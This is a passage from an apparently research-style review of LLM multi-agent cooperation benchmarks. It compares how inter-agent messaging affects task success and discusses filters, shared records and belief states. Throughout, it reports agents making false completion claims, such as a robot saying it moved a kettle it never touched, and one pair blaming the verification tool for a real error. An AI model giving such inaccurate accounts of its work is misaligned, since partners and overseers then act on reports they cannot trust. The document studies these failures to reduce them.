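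Another of their examples is closer to the kettle episode. An agent said it had found the wineglass in a bedroom cabinet, then picked up a dish bowl and put it on the kitchen table. Its partners wrote that the agent already had the wineglass and turned to the plate and the water glass. Nobody looked for the wineglass again, and the run ended without it. The false statement did harm because the partners sensibly divided the work and left the wineglass to the agent that said it was handling it.

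### Whether ungrounded references cause the failures

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that the content of the messages, above all the references to things neither agent had seen, caused the drop in success. They did not test this directly, since none of their conditions removed ungrounded references while keeping the rest of the conversation. The grounded alignment gap excludes these references only in a calculation made after the run, when the agents have already read them and acted.

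The differences between conditions only weakly support their explanation. The share of ungrounded handles was between 60 and 69 per cent in every messaging condition, while success ranged from 39 to 53 per cent. The pooled alignment gap was worse under costed messaging than under free messaging (−0.15 against −0.05), yet costed messaging produced more successes. The total number of references in ordinary words fits the differences in success better, because it was probably much higher when messages were free. But almost anything that increases with the number of messages, such as interruptions or prompt length, would fit equally well.

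Failing pairs may also produce more ungrounded references. Agents that can't find a lamp keep writing about it, while agents that find it quickly can use its handle and move on. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when studying corrections. Parallel runs with corrections succeeded 6.7 points less often than runs without them, apparently because agents made corrections when runs were already going wrong. Among runs with a similar number of mistakenly grabbed objects, those with corrections did slightly better.

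Another possible explanation is that dialogue removed a backup. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did not propose or test this hypothesis. Two agents that work without talking and both pursue every object are inefficient, but if one gets stuck or wrongly decides that it has finished, the other carries on. When agents use dialogue to divide the work, each object depends on one agent.

Suppose that a task involves three objects, and that each agent has a 90 per cent chance of dealing with any one of them. If the agents divide the objects between them, they complete the task with a probability of

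0.9³ = 0.73

If both attempt every object and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds with a given object is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the probability for the task is

0.99³ = 0.97

The real advantage would be smaller, because two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A backup would also help explain the early stops. Without messages, an agent that wrongly believes the task is done stops only its own work, whereas a confirmation sent between agents can stop both. False claims and the loss of a backup may therefore be parts of the same failure, in which the claim does harm by persuading the second agent to stop.

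Some evidence counts against this hypothesis. Chang and colleagues' silent pairs completed no more PARTNR tasks than a single agent did, so a second agent may not be much of a backup. The amount of duplication also doesn't predict success once agents can talk. Pairs with free messaging duplicated far more than pairs with costed messaging but completed fewer tasks. In Liu and colleagues' parallel tasks, the success rate was 9 points lower in runs where agents tried to grab the same object, although those teams had a tight step limit, which left little room for wasted actions.

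Running a single Sonnet agent on the same episodes would help to separate these explanations. If one agent alone completed about half the tasks, much of the silent pairs' success would come from the second attempt, and costed messaging would only have brought pairs back to the level of a single agent. If it completed about 70 per cent, the messages themselves, or the interruptions they caused, would have to be reducing the pairs' success.

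To test the effect of the messages directly, researchers could save the simulator's state just before a false or ungrounded statement and run the episode from there with different messages. The partner would receive the original message in some runs, the same message without the false or ungrounded part in others, and a harmless message of the same length in the rest. The harmless message would still trigger a new planning decision, so it would show how much damage the interruption alone causes. Each version would need several runs because a model can choose differently from the same starting point, and the kettle episode's scores of 83.3 per cent in silence and zero with messages may come from just one run of each kind.

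## Other cooperative tasks in which messages helped or harmed

Messages lowered success in PARTNR but raised it in MECoBench, the set of household tasks in which Liu and colleagues counted false completion claims. All four models they tested both ways did better with messages. The largest gain was for one model whose pairs completed 18 per cent of tasks without messages and 82 per cent with them.

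### Household tasks in which talking helped

MECoBench uses simulated apartments with four kinds of room. Each of its 96 tasks involves moving two to seven objects, such as food that belongs in the fridge. Liu and colleagues ran every task in both a parallel version, with all rooms open to every agent, and a sequential version, with handovers. The agents see images of their surroundings instead of reading a list of objects.

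At every step, each agent decides whether to send a message, reads the others' messages, and then chooses an action. Sending a message doesn't use up an action, as under free messaging in PARTNR, but here the agents learn each other's plans before they act. The prompt also tells them to stay silent if a message would be redundant, speculative or misleading.

These are the success rates for the four models:

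| Model | One agent, parallel | Silent pair, parallel | Talking pair, parallel | Silent pair, sequential | Talking pair, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 71.9% | 83.3% | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.4% | 86.5% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.3% | 58.3% | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 35.4% | 27.4% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Messages made the biggest difference in the sequential tasks. A handover works only when the two agents are within two metres of each other, which is hard to arrange without communicating. Pairs of Qwen3.5 9B agents failed 90 per cent of their handovers without messages and 40 per cent with them.

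In the parallel tasks, messages added between 7 and 22 percentage points. Some of this gain only offset the disadvantage of having a second agent. A team shares a budget of 60 steps, so each member of a pair gets 30, and agents that duplicate each other's work soon run out of steps. Gemma's silent pairs did worse than a single agent, and messages only raised them to the single agent's level.

Liu and colleagues report that messages matter more in bigger teams. This is true of Qwen3-VL 32B, where teams that exchanged messages led silent teams by 22 points with two agents, 33 with three and 38 with four. But for the 8B version, the lead fell from 19 points with two agents to 13 with three and 15 with four.

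All four models have open weights, and Liu and colleagues published no silent runs for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Talking agents also get an extra call to the model before each action, so part of the gain in parallel tasks may come from the additional reasoning about the task. This is less likely to explain the results in sequential tasks, because an agent can't work out when its partner will be at the door just by reasoning more.

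### Wrong or missing information at the start

MECoBench's agents normally start with a list of where each object may be. For example, one task description puts one toy on the bathroom counter and another on a sofa in the kitchen. Liu and colleagues supply this list because they want to study cooperation rather than search. The list also makes messages about unseen objects much safer than in PARTNR, because an agent that mentions a toy it has not seen yet is making a forecast reference based on a reliable source.

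To test less reliable information, they added 30 per cent more locations to the list, all of them false. In another version they removed the locations altogether. Both tests used parallel tasks and compared one agent with a talking pair:

| Model | Accurate locations | False locations added | No locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.62% → 91.67% | 76.04% → 82.29% | 32.29% → 34.38% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.33% → 75.00% | 54.17% → 69.79% | 21.88% → 26.04% |
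| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.42% → 88.54% | 78.12% → 81.25% | 29.17% → 29.17% |

(The list of model identifiers gives GPT-5-mini as GPT-5.4 mini.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that talking agents can compensate for misleading information, and that a second agent brings the largest relative gain when the information is noisy. Testing the first conclusion requires a comparison with a silent pair, since a second agent might help just by searching elsewhere. The second conclusion depends on which of their figures are right. In their main results, pairs with accurate locations scored 80.2 per cent for Qwen3-VL 32B and 93.8 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B, both about five points higher than in this comparison. With those higher scores, both models gain more from a partner when the locations are accurate than when they are noisy.

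The errors were also milder than those in the kettle episode, where the robot's false claim gave its partner a reason to stop looking. Here both agents had the same false entries, and the true locations apparently stayed on the list, so an agent that found an empty shelf could try the next entry.

The version without locations is most like PARTNR, because the agents have to search. Every model succeeded far less often in this version, and a talking partner helped much less reliably. Liu and colleagues tested nine models, of which five did better with a partner, three did slightly worse and one did not change. They published no results for silent pairs in this version either. The best evidence that messages help therefore comes from tasks in which the agents hardly needed to search.

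Even with the list, reports of found objects had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used keywords to identify these reports in the agents' messages. In parallel tasks, the success rate was 5.0 points higher in runs with such a report than in runs without one, but in sequential tasks it was 6.7 points lower. These are correlations across all the models, so they may reflect which models send reports and which tasks prompt them. The keyword search also counts false reports, such as the one about the wineglass, along with true ones. Requests for a specific action, such as fetching the second apple, were more consistently associated with success (+12.2 points in parallel tasks and +13.1 in sequential ones).

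### Coding agents that avoided conflicts but still failed

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks and found that messages had almost no effect on success. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same open-source software, working on its own copy of the code. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible but usually involved the same parts of the code, and each agent could read only its own feature's description.

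GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9 per cent of tasks whether or not they could send messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded in 25.9 per cent with messages and 27.3 per cent without. A single GPT-5 agent that had to add both features succeeded in about 48 per cent.

The messages prevented many merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents were good at agreeing on where each would edit but neglected what the code should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, mostly about line numbers. One reported the wrong default value for a setting, and its partner, which had earlier given the right value, never corrected it.

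CooperBench's merging procedure is another explanation. If an ordinary merge does not produce code that passes the tests, the program tries keeping both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, and then has a small language model reconcile them. With ordinary merging alone, messages raised success from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent for GPT-5 and from 12.3 to 16.7 per cent for Claude, with little change for the three weaker models. The additional merging steps then repaired many of the silent pairs' conflicts, so the benchmark could largely fix without messages the problem that messages had helped with.

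This resembles the result in PARTNR, where messages greatly reduced duplicated actions without improving success. False completion claims also appeared in CooperBench. One agent promised to add two parameters to some code and later reported that it had. The merged code contained only one of them, and the tests failed. Unlike an agent in PARTNR, the partner could not have checked the claim, because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code.

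### A strategy game in which agreement did the damage

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in these comparisons in a strategy game between two teams of two players. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map, and a team wins by destroying its opponents' command centres. Both teams had the same two models, but only one team could chat. Each player on that team gave its orders and a message in the same reply, and its teammate read the message on the next turn, much as under free messaging in PARTNR.

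The chatting teams had these results against their silent copies:

| Models in each team | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

Only the strongest team's result, 6 wins and 18 losses, is hard to attribute to chance. Two equal teams would split 24 games at least that unevenly about 2 per cent of the time. The team lost all eight of its games on one map, King of the Hill, and won six and lost ten on the other two maps.

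False reports do not explain these losses. Artiles and colleagues checked players' claims that a barracks was ready against the state of the game. All 33 of the strongest team's claims were true, but 21 of Haiku's 25 were false. In one game, Haiku's teammate held back its soldiers on turn 37 to wait for reinforcements, but Haiku's first military unit did not appear until turn 66. Haiku's team made the most false completion claims, yet it won as many games as it lost and was not the team that chat harmed most.

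The strongest team's problem was a bad plan that both players supported. In 15 of its 24 games, they agreed to save resources for additional command centres but completed only one. In 22 of the 24 games, the team had produced less military than its silent opponent by turn 50.

Artiles and colleagues then replayed three of the lost games on King of the Hill with the same starting conditions and changed only the chat. Whenever one player proposed an extra command centre, a language model edited the teammate's next message to remove any support for the idea and add an objection such as "do not save for or build a hill CC", keeping the rest. It edited 16 messages between turns 30 and 50. The chatting team won all three games. By turn 50 it had spent an average of 547 resources on its military, compared with 320 in the unedited games, and its opponent had spent 510.

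This experiment comes closer than anything in the PARTNR study to a direct test of message content, because the agents could still talk and only some of their words changed. But each edit both removed an agreement and added good strategic advice from researchers who already knew which plan had failed. Deleting the agreement without inserting an objection would have shown whether agreement alone caused the losses. The edits also did not concern invented entities, since both players knew that the command centre was only a proposal. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen after removing invented references from a conversation.

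### Tasks that no agent could do alone

In some tasks, no agent has enough information to succeed alone. Studies of these tasks usually have no condition in which agents work without messages, but they can show which faults in messages accompany failure.

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gave three "director" agents different views of the same target structure made of coloured blocks. The directors had 20 turns to guide a builder, which could see what it had built but not the target. A judge model rated, from 0 to 1, whether each director's private reasoning identified a missing block and gave its correct position and size. Seven proprietary models averaged 0.83 and eight open-weight models 0.66. But the builder made less progress with the proprietary directors (0.39) than with the open-weight ones (0.53).

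Nath and colleagues trace this to corrections. Directors that made good use of their own view noticed more mistakes and asked the builder to remove more blocks. Because several directors each pointed out different mistakes, the builder spent turns taking the structure apart. Excess removals accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in progress among the 15 models. Some models differed greatly from the averages, and the proprietary Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress of all. The study also used GPT-4o-mini as both the builder and the judge. Even so, the results suggest that messages based on accurate observations can hold a team back if several of them take up the same partner's time.

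Nath and colleagues also compared turns in which the builder made a recommended move with turns in which it did not. The quality of the directors' individual reasoning was almost the same in both, but the turns differed in whether the directors' combined messages contained enough information to identify a correct move.

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) studied 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents solving four types of puzzle. In one kind of puzzle, an agent describes a row of abstract symbols to a partner that has to reproduce it. The pairs solved 60.5 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-4o then identified the faults in each conversation.

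Hernandez and Wilson's "grounding" failures are vague, wordy or redundant messages, not references to unseen things. They appeared in 63 per cent of failed conversations and 42 per cent of successful ones. "Verification" failures, which include declaring a puzzle finished too soon, were more common in successful conversations (89 per cent) than in failed ones (70 per cent). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may check their work more often and so have more chances to make such mistakes. But after accounting for the other faults and the type of puzzle, they found that verification failures were associated with lower success.

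In MECoBench, by contrast, no run with a false completion claim succeeded. One possible reason for the difference is that PARLEY's agents are often told clearly whether they have succeeded. In a puzzle about matching two grids, a tool reports how many differences remain, so a pair that claims to have finished too early can discover the mistake and continue. But one pair, told that a difference remained, blamed "an error in the verification system".

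Ignoring feedback was the fault most closely associated with failure, appearing in 79 per cent of failed conversations and 22 per cent of successful ones. This may be partly because failed conversations often ran longer and gave the agents more chances to repeat an error. Hernandez and Wilson also added six instructions to the prompt, including instructions to treat guesses as hypotheses and trust tools over intuition. Success rose to 70.5 per cent in 200 further conversations, but they tested all six instructions together, so it is unclear which ones helped.

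### What might explain the different results

The tasks with a silent comparison differ in several ways at once:

| Task | Effect of messages on success | Locations supplied at the start | Partner needed | When the partner reads a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −18 to −31 points | No | In some tasks | At its next decision |
| MECoBench, parallel | +7 to +22 points | Yes | No | Before it acts |
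| MECoBench, sequential | +3 to +65 points | Yes | Yes | Before it acts |
| CooperBench | No clear effect | Each agent has the code | Yes | At its next step |
| TextCraft, strongest team | 6 wins, 18 losses | No | No | On the next turn |

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether messages help more when the agents need each other. They ran the same 96 tasks in two versions that differed in which rooms each agent could enter. For three of the four models, messages helped more in the sequential version, which restricted the rooms. The fourth, Qwen3-VL 8B, could hardly do the sequential tasks at all. Restricting the rooms makes handovers necessary, but it also prevents a team without messages from succeeding by having both agents attempt everything. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

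In CooperBench, messages did not help pairs of coding agents, even though each agent needed its partner. Neither agent knew what its partner's feature was supposed to do, so silent pairs could not succeed by duplicating each other's work.

Duplication probably explains part of the contrast between PARTNR and the parallel tasks in MECoBench. In PARTNR, Sonnet's silent agents duplicated almost every choice and still completed most of their tasks, apparently with thousands of steps to spare. MECoBench's pairs had 30 steps each, so dividing the work mattered much more. None of these studies tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by running silent and talking pairs on one benchmark under both a low and a high step limit.

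It is also untested whether the supplied list of locations explains the effect of messages. Liu and colleagues removed the list and the messages separately, but published no results with both removed. Running silent pairs without the list would fill this gap. If messages helped with the list and did harm without it, references to unseen objects would be a much more likely cause of the harm.

The available figures do not clearly show that a wrong search uses a larger share of an agent's budget in PARTNR than in MECoBench, although Dongre and Hakkani-Tür emphasize that miscommunication in a physical setting "costs real steps". In PARTNR, carrying the kettle from the entryway to the dining room took 359 steps, which is 4 per cent of a budget of 10,000 or 18 per cent of a budget of 2,000. An agent in MECoBench can enter another room, walk to a cabinet and open it in three actions, or 10 per cent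 of its 30. No study here varied only the share of the budget that a search uses.

There is better evidence that the timing of messages matters. Artiles and colleagues tried a version of their game in which teammates exchanged messages before choosing their orders, as in MECoBench. On King of the Hill, the strongest team won five of eight games this way, compared with none of eight when messages arrived a turn later. The change also gave each player a second call to the model on every turn, so additional reasoning may explain some of the improvement. None of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's conditions included such an exchange before each action.

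The age of the models does not explain the overall pattern. The team with the newest models in TextCraft lost the most from chatting, while the small Qwen3-VL 8B gained from messages in MECoBench's parallel tasks. Newer models might still do better in PARTNR, but the other studies used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the harm would remain with current models.

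## Making senders report only what they have seen

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents could send messages that their own records didn't support. One remedy is to have a program, instead of the language model, report what an agent has seen by copying its object records to the other agent. Another is to let the agents keep writing messages but have a program check them before they are sent. Copying has been tested much more thoroughly in a simulated house.

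### Copying object records between agents

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran that test with the silent PARTNR agents. Both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start, and each adds to its world graph only the objects it sees itself. Whenever the agents share a room, the simulator performs an object *knowledge exchange*, writing the true position and state of every object either agent knows about into both world graphs.

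The program reads these values from the simulator, but at least one of the agents already has each value. Only the two agents move things, and each records its own moves, so the newer of two conflicting records is always right. If the robot saw a cup on the table and the human later put it in the sink, both graphs will show it in the sink. Real robots could do the same by timestamping each record and keeping the newer one, but this would fail if someone else moved the cup.

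The exchange includes only objects that at least one agent has found, which rules out invented and forecast references. It also rules out false completion claims, because it includes no plans or statements about progress. The agents can still misinterpret what they receive. New entries are not labeled, so an agent that sees a cup added to its list can't tell that its partner found it.

Szlatincsán and colleagues also tested *partner-state observation*. An agent in the same room as its partner gets a short description of what the partner is visibly doing, such as "Picking apple_0". When they are apart, it learns only that the partner is in another room. This condition also shares whatever the partner can currently see, so the agent gets some information about objects too.

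The table shows the success rate and the average number of simulator steps for all four planners on the same 1,000 tasks:

| Planner | Neither | Knowledge exchange | Partner's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9%, 4,214 | 54.3%, 4,914 | 58.8%, 4,022 | 62.3%, 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | 76.0%, 3,056 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 77.5%, 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4%, 4,118 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 81.1%, 2,911 |
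| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3%, 3,857 | 82.2%, 2,951 | 83.6%, 3,112 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

Knowledge exchange mainly saved time for Gemini and DeepSeek, and it made little difference to the larger Llama model. The smallest planner's success rate fell by 6.6 points, which is three times the standard error of the difference. When that planner also received its partner's state, its success rate rose slightly above its original level.

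Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the small model's losses to the missing labels, but they did not test that explanation, and another of their results complicates it. The small model's episodes were 43 per cent shorter when both agents had the complete, current object list throughout, so a long list was not enough to slow it down. The partner's moves also changed that list without explanation, which should have caused similar confusion if missing labels were the whole problem.

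### Knowing what the partner is doing

Sharing object records did little to reduce the agents' unnecessary work. Szlatincsán and colleagues measured *extraneous effort*, the share of actions that moved something needlessly. Knowledge exchange reduced it from 44 to 38 per cent for Gemini and from 38 to 35 per cent for DeepSeek, but increased it for both Llama models. An agent that learns about a cup still doesn't know whether its partner is already going to fetch it, so both may go after it. Even with the complete object list, extraneous effort fell only to 86 and 94 per cent of its original level for the two Llama models.

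Seeing the partner's state reduced extraneous effort for all four planners, to 33 per cent for Gemini and 28 per cent for DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that it mainly improves the quality of the work. But the changes in success ranged from −2.1 to +1.3 points and could all be due to chance.

In a further set of runs, the agents had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. This lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. Extraneous effort fell in 11 of them, so collisions were not the main problem. The researchers suspect that agents skipped steps because they expected the partner to do them. If so, an agent's own prediction can lead it to treat undone work as finished, as the robot's kettle message did to the simulated human.

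### What removing false references might gain

A perfect filter on dialogue would remove false statements about objects but would not add true ones. At best, each agent would have complete and correct reports of what its partner had found. Knowledge exchange already gives such reports to agents that share a room, without errors or delay. For the three stronger planners, it changed success by less than one percentage point compared with silence.

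Removing false references might therefore raise the success rate of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's talking pairs back to that of their silent pairs. If false references caused the entire loss, the gain would be 18 points under costed messaging and 29 under free messaging. The exchange gives little reason to expect a success rate far above that of the silent pairs, although agents might finish sooner.

This is only a rough guide, partly because messages can travel between rooms, while the exchange works only within one. A message from the kitchen could save a partner in the bedroom a search that, with the exchange, it would finish before the two met. The runs with a complete object list show the effect of removing this restriction for the Llama models. The larger model needed 43 per cent fewer steps with the list but saved almost none with the exchange, so the exchange probably gave it the same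 information too late. Even with the list, its success rate was only 76.9 per cent.

The two channels also carry different things. A filtered message can still contain a plan or a request, and its arrival triggers a new planning decision. Exchanged records go straight into the receiver's world graph, where its skills can use them. Even a true message adds nothing to that graph, so the receiver may be unable to pick up an object it has only read about.

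Finally, none of the four planners was among the three that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested. The exchange's effect on simulator steps ranged from a 25 per cent reduction to a 17 per cent increase, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's. A direct comparison would require running the same planner on the same episodes under four conditions: no communication, ordinary dialogue, filtered dialogue and knowledge exchange.

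### One memory for the whole team

Liu and colleagues replaced messages with a *shared memory* in MECoBench. Every agent reads and rewrites the same record, which lists the objects found in each room and each agent's location, plans and held objects. An agent can reserve a subtask by marking it as planned, then update the entry as it picks up the object and delivers it.

Several instructions for this memory address false completion claims. Agents must not record an action as completed when they have only just chosen it, and they may mark a subtask as satisfied only after the environment confirms it. They must not guess what another agent has done. The first of these would have applied to the kettle robot if, as seems likely, it reported the expected result of a command it had just issued.

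However, no program rejects an entry that breaks these instructions. A false entry could do more damage here than in a conversation, because it may overwrite a correct one and leave no trace of the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues tested the shared memory with Qwen3-VL models. Compared with messages, it raised the success rate in parallel tasks and used far fewer tokens. It lowered the success rate in sequential tasks, and they suggest that handovers still need explicit messages about time and place.

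The gain in parallel tasks may have little to do with how accurate the agents' reports were. Reserving subtasks also keeps two agents from fetching the same object, and the agents made faster early progress with fewer conflicts. Liu and colleagues counted false completion claims only in runs with ordinary messages, so it is unclear whether the shared memory contained fewer of them.

### Sending camera views to a leader

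A sender can also share what its camera sees, so that the receiver doesn't have to rely on the sender's description. In one version of MECoBench, worker agents report to a leader, which gives every agent its next instruction. Liu and colleagues compared written reports alone with written reports plus each worker's current camera views.

The pictures helped both models make progress earlier in the task. They raised the success rate and the share of subtasks completed for Gemma 4 31B, but lowered both for Qwen3-VL 32B. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's stronger visual abilities. With only two models, it could have another cause, such as how well each one handles a long prompt with many images.

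A leader that can see the worker's view may notice that the "wineglass" is really a bowl. But the pictures are small, at 256 by 256 pixels for each of four directions, and they show only the present. If a worker claims to have searched the bedroom ten steps ago, an accurate picture of the kitchen can't confirm it. The leader can also introduce its own errors, because its instructions are ordinary text.

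### Checking a message before it goes out

A program could instead compare each draft message with the sender's world graph. Chakraborty and colleagues define a hallucination as a mention of any object or state that the scene description does not support, and the same definition can be used to test messages. The simplest version of the program extracts every handle and looks for it in the graph. If a handle is not in the graph, the program can delete it, return the draft to the model or label the object as unseen.

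PARTNR already filters actions this way, with a grammar that limits a model to handles it knows. Extending the grammar to messages would require control over how the model chooses each token. Szlatincsán and colleagues had this control over the Llama models, which they ran themselves, but not over Gemini or DeepSeek, which they used through an online service. Those two could name unknown objects in their actions and still had the highest success rates. An action with a wrong handle fails and the agent can try again, whereas a wrong handle in a message causes problems later, when the partner goes looking for the object.

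For models behind an online service, the check would have to come after the model has written its draft. The program could then send the draft back with a list of the unsupported handles. Because the check would use only the sender's world graph, it could establish that the sender had not seen those things, but not whether they exist.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds checks like these into a cooperative game. Four to eight agents, each with a limited view of a grid, collect resources and carry them to warehouses. Each message contains a line about the sender's own state, a line of observations and one sentence that the language model writes freely. The program rejects invented quantities, as well as coordinates and claims about capacity that the sender's information does not support. A false statement without any of these, such as "I have already searched this side", would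 presumably pass.

The protocol combines these checks with a fixed message format, so comparing runs with and without it does not separate the effect of the checks from that of the format. A format can help by itself. Chu and colleagues tested protocols that organized the conversation without checking whether the agents' statements were true, in two other tasks that did not involve moving through a space. When two agents answered questions using evidence divided between them, typed messages raised the average scores of all five models by 0.8 to 7.4 points out of 100 and shortened messages by 45 to 73 per cent. When five agents scheduled a meeting, adding separate phases for searching, proposing and voting raised success by 23.5 to 40 points.

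Dongre and Hakkani-Tür propose more structured messages as future work, but they tested neither these nor any filter. None of the household studies discussed here checked messages against the sender's world graph or labelled forecasts as unseen.

### One message, rewritten

Suppose that the robot in the toy pineapple episode has put the pineapple on counter_68 but has not found the toy food. Suppose also that it gets the counter's number wrong, and that the house has no counter_70. The table shows its draft and two ways of changing it:

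| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Draft | toy_pineapple_0 is on counter_70 in kitchen_1. Put toy_food_1 beside it. |
| Unknown handles deleted | toy_pineapple_0 is in kitchen_1. |
| Corrected, with the forecast labelled | toy_pineapple_0 is on counter_68 in kitchen_1. I have not found the toy food. If you find it, put it beside the pineapple. |

The strict filter removes the invented counter, but it also removes the request about the toy food, a useful forecast that gives the partner something to look for and a place to put it. The third version keeps the plan and labels the food as unseen by the robot. This works only if the partner notices the label, which is uncertain. In Gong and colleagues' question-answering experiments, describing a draft as unverified hardly changed how often receivers adopted its mistakes.

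The check should use a world graph that includes every room and piece of furniture the agent knows. The observation sets in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's study seem to contain little besides movable objects, so a filter based on them would delete kitchen_1 and even the correct counter. The partner would then hear about a pineapple but not where it is.

A more thorough program could compare facts as well as handles, for example by looking up where the sender's graph places the pineapple. Neither check catches everything:

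| Statement in the message | Does a handle check stop it? | Does a check of handles and facts stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pineapple is on a counter that does not exist | Yes | Yes |
| The pineapple is on counter_69, when the sender's graph places it on counter_68 | No | Yes |
| Two toys that the sender has seen are side by side, when its graph places them apart | No | Yes |
| A cup is on the table, when the partner has moved it out of the sender's sight | No | No |
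| The first phase is complete, with no handles | No | No |
| Please look for toy_food_1, which the sender has not seen | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the agents use handles. Under free messaging, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents mostly used ordinary words, so a handle check would miss about six in seven references, including most of those in the kettle episode. Rejecting handles might even lead agents to write "the kettle" instead. If a program recognized ordinary words, strict deletion would remove most of what the agents were discussing, because most references in ordinary words were to things that neither agent had seen.

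Stopping the kettle claim would require a check on events. The program could compare each completion claim with the sender's action history and deliver it only if the history contained a successful action of the right kind. The robot had never picked up or placed a kettle, so its first message would have failed this check. Under free messaging, the program would also have to hold the message until the accompanying action had finished. This would delay some useful reports but stop agents from announcing results before they happen.

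Anyone testing such a filter should judge it by completed tasks, not by the alignment gap. If the filter removes every ungrounded reference, the pooled gap equals the grounded gap, which cannot be negative. The pooled gap would therefore improve even if the agents completed no more tasks.

### Returning a failed plan with the reasons

*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), an earlier system, let the agents talk freely and checked only the plan they agreed on. The agents were robot arms working together at a table, and GPT-4 wrote each arm's side of the conversation. At the end of a discussion, the last speaker summarized who would do what. A program then checked the plan's format, whether it obeyed the rules of the task, whether each arm could reach its target and whether the arms would collide. If a check failed, the program added the reason to every agent's prompt and the discussion resumed.

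Mandi and colleagues compared this with a version in which the program still rejected bad plans but gave no detailed reasons. They allowed those runs twice as many steps, to make up for the lost attempts at replanning. The success rates were:

| Task | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pack groceries | 44% | 35% |
| Arrange a cabinet | 75% | 70% |
| Sweep the floor | 95% | 95% |
| Make a sandwich | 80% | 35% |
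| Sort cubes | 93% | 53% |
| Move a rope | 65% | 45% |

With about 20 runs per task, only the gains for the sandwich and the cubes are clearly larger than chance would explain. Each robot making the sandwich saw the food on its own side of the table, but the robots sorting cubes all saw the same scene. The reasons therefore did more than make up for missing observations. They probably also helped the agents deal with other limits, such as how far each arm could reach.

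This method prevents impossible actions but not false messages. A robot could still claim to have moved a kettle, and its partner could believe it, as long as the final plan was physically possible. PARTNR's simulator also returned errors, and the kettle robot apparently received one when it tried to move an object without a handle, but its partner had already read that the kettle was in the entryway.

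The simulated robots in both studies had accurate information about their surroundings. Mandi and colleagues also tried their system with a real robot arm, which used an object detector and worked with a person to sort blocks. The pair succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected mistakes in the scene description and in the robot's replies, and in 13 when the person did not. Most of the trouble came from the detector, which sometimes led the robot to pick up the wrong block. A robot like this could therefore mislead its partner even if it reported exactly what its records contain.

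Matching words to objects can cause the same problem in a simulator. In MECoBench, an agent describes the object it wants, and a model chooses a matching handle from the objects in view. Liu and colleagues instructed that model to pick the closest match when unsure instead of returning nothing. This may be how an agent that had announced a wineglass ended up carrying a dish bowl. The bowl was in view and its handle was real, so a check for unknown handles would not have caught the error.

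## Making receivers check what they are told

Checks on the sender cannot catch an honest report that has gone out of date. Agents that copy object records, as in the exchange Szlatincsán and colleagues tested, can correct outdated ones when they meet, but agents that only talk need a way to doubt, confirm or drop what they have heard. In one early attempt, each agent kept a written list of what it currently believed.

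### A written belief state

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, tried this in a text game about bomb disposal. Three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb had to be cut with up to three coloured wire cutters in the right order, and each agent carried two of the three colours. An agent saw only the room it was in, had to inspect a bomb to learn its sequence, and could message both teammates every round.

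The agents sometimes referred to bombs that did not exist, or stated the sequence of a bomb they had not inspected. Li and colleagues attributed these errors to the lack of an explicit record, so they had the agents keep a short written record of their beliefs and update it after every observation. When an agent called Alpha inspected bomb 1, for example, it changed the entry for the bomb's sequence from "unknown" to "red".

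When GPT-4 agents kept a belief state, their share of invalid actions fell from 28.2 to 13.9 per cent. The teams defused all the bombs with or without it, but the average number of rounds fell from 28.3 to 12.3, which Li and colleagues describe as a 130 per cent gain in efficiency. They ran only three trials per condition, though the difference in rounds is far larger than the variation between trials. They planned the same comparison for ChatGPT but published no result for it with a belief state.

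Adding the belief state helped GPT-4 in this game, but the comparison doesn't show why. The agents could see only the last two rounds of their history, so the belief state was also their long-term memory. Updating it gave the model an extra chance to reason and repeated important facts close to the point where it chose an action. Li and colleagues did not test agents with a complete history and no belief state. PARTNR's planner already keeps its earlier thoughts and actions in the prompt, so it would probably gain less from a belief state.

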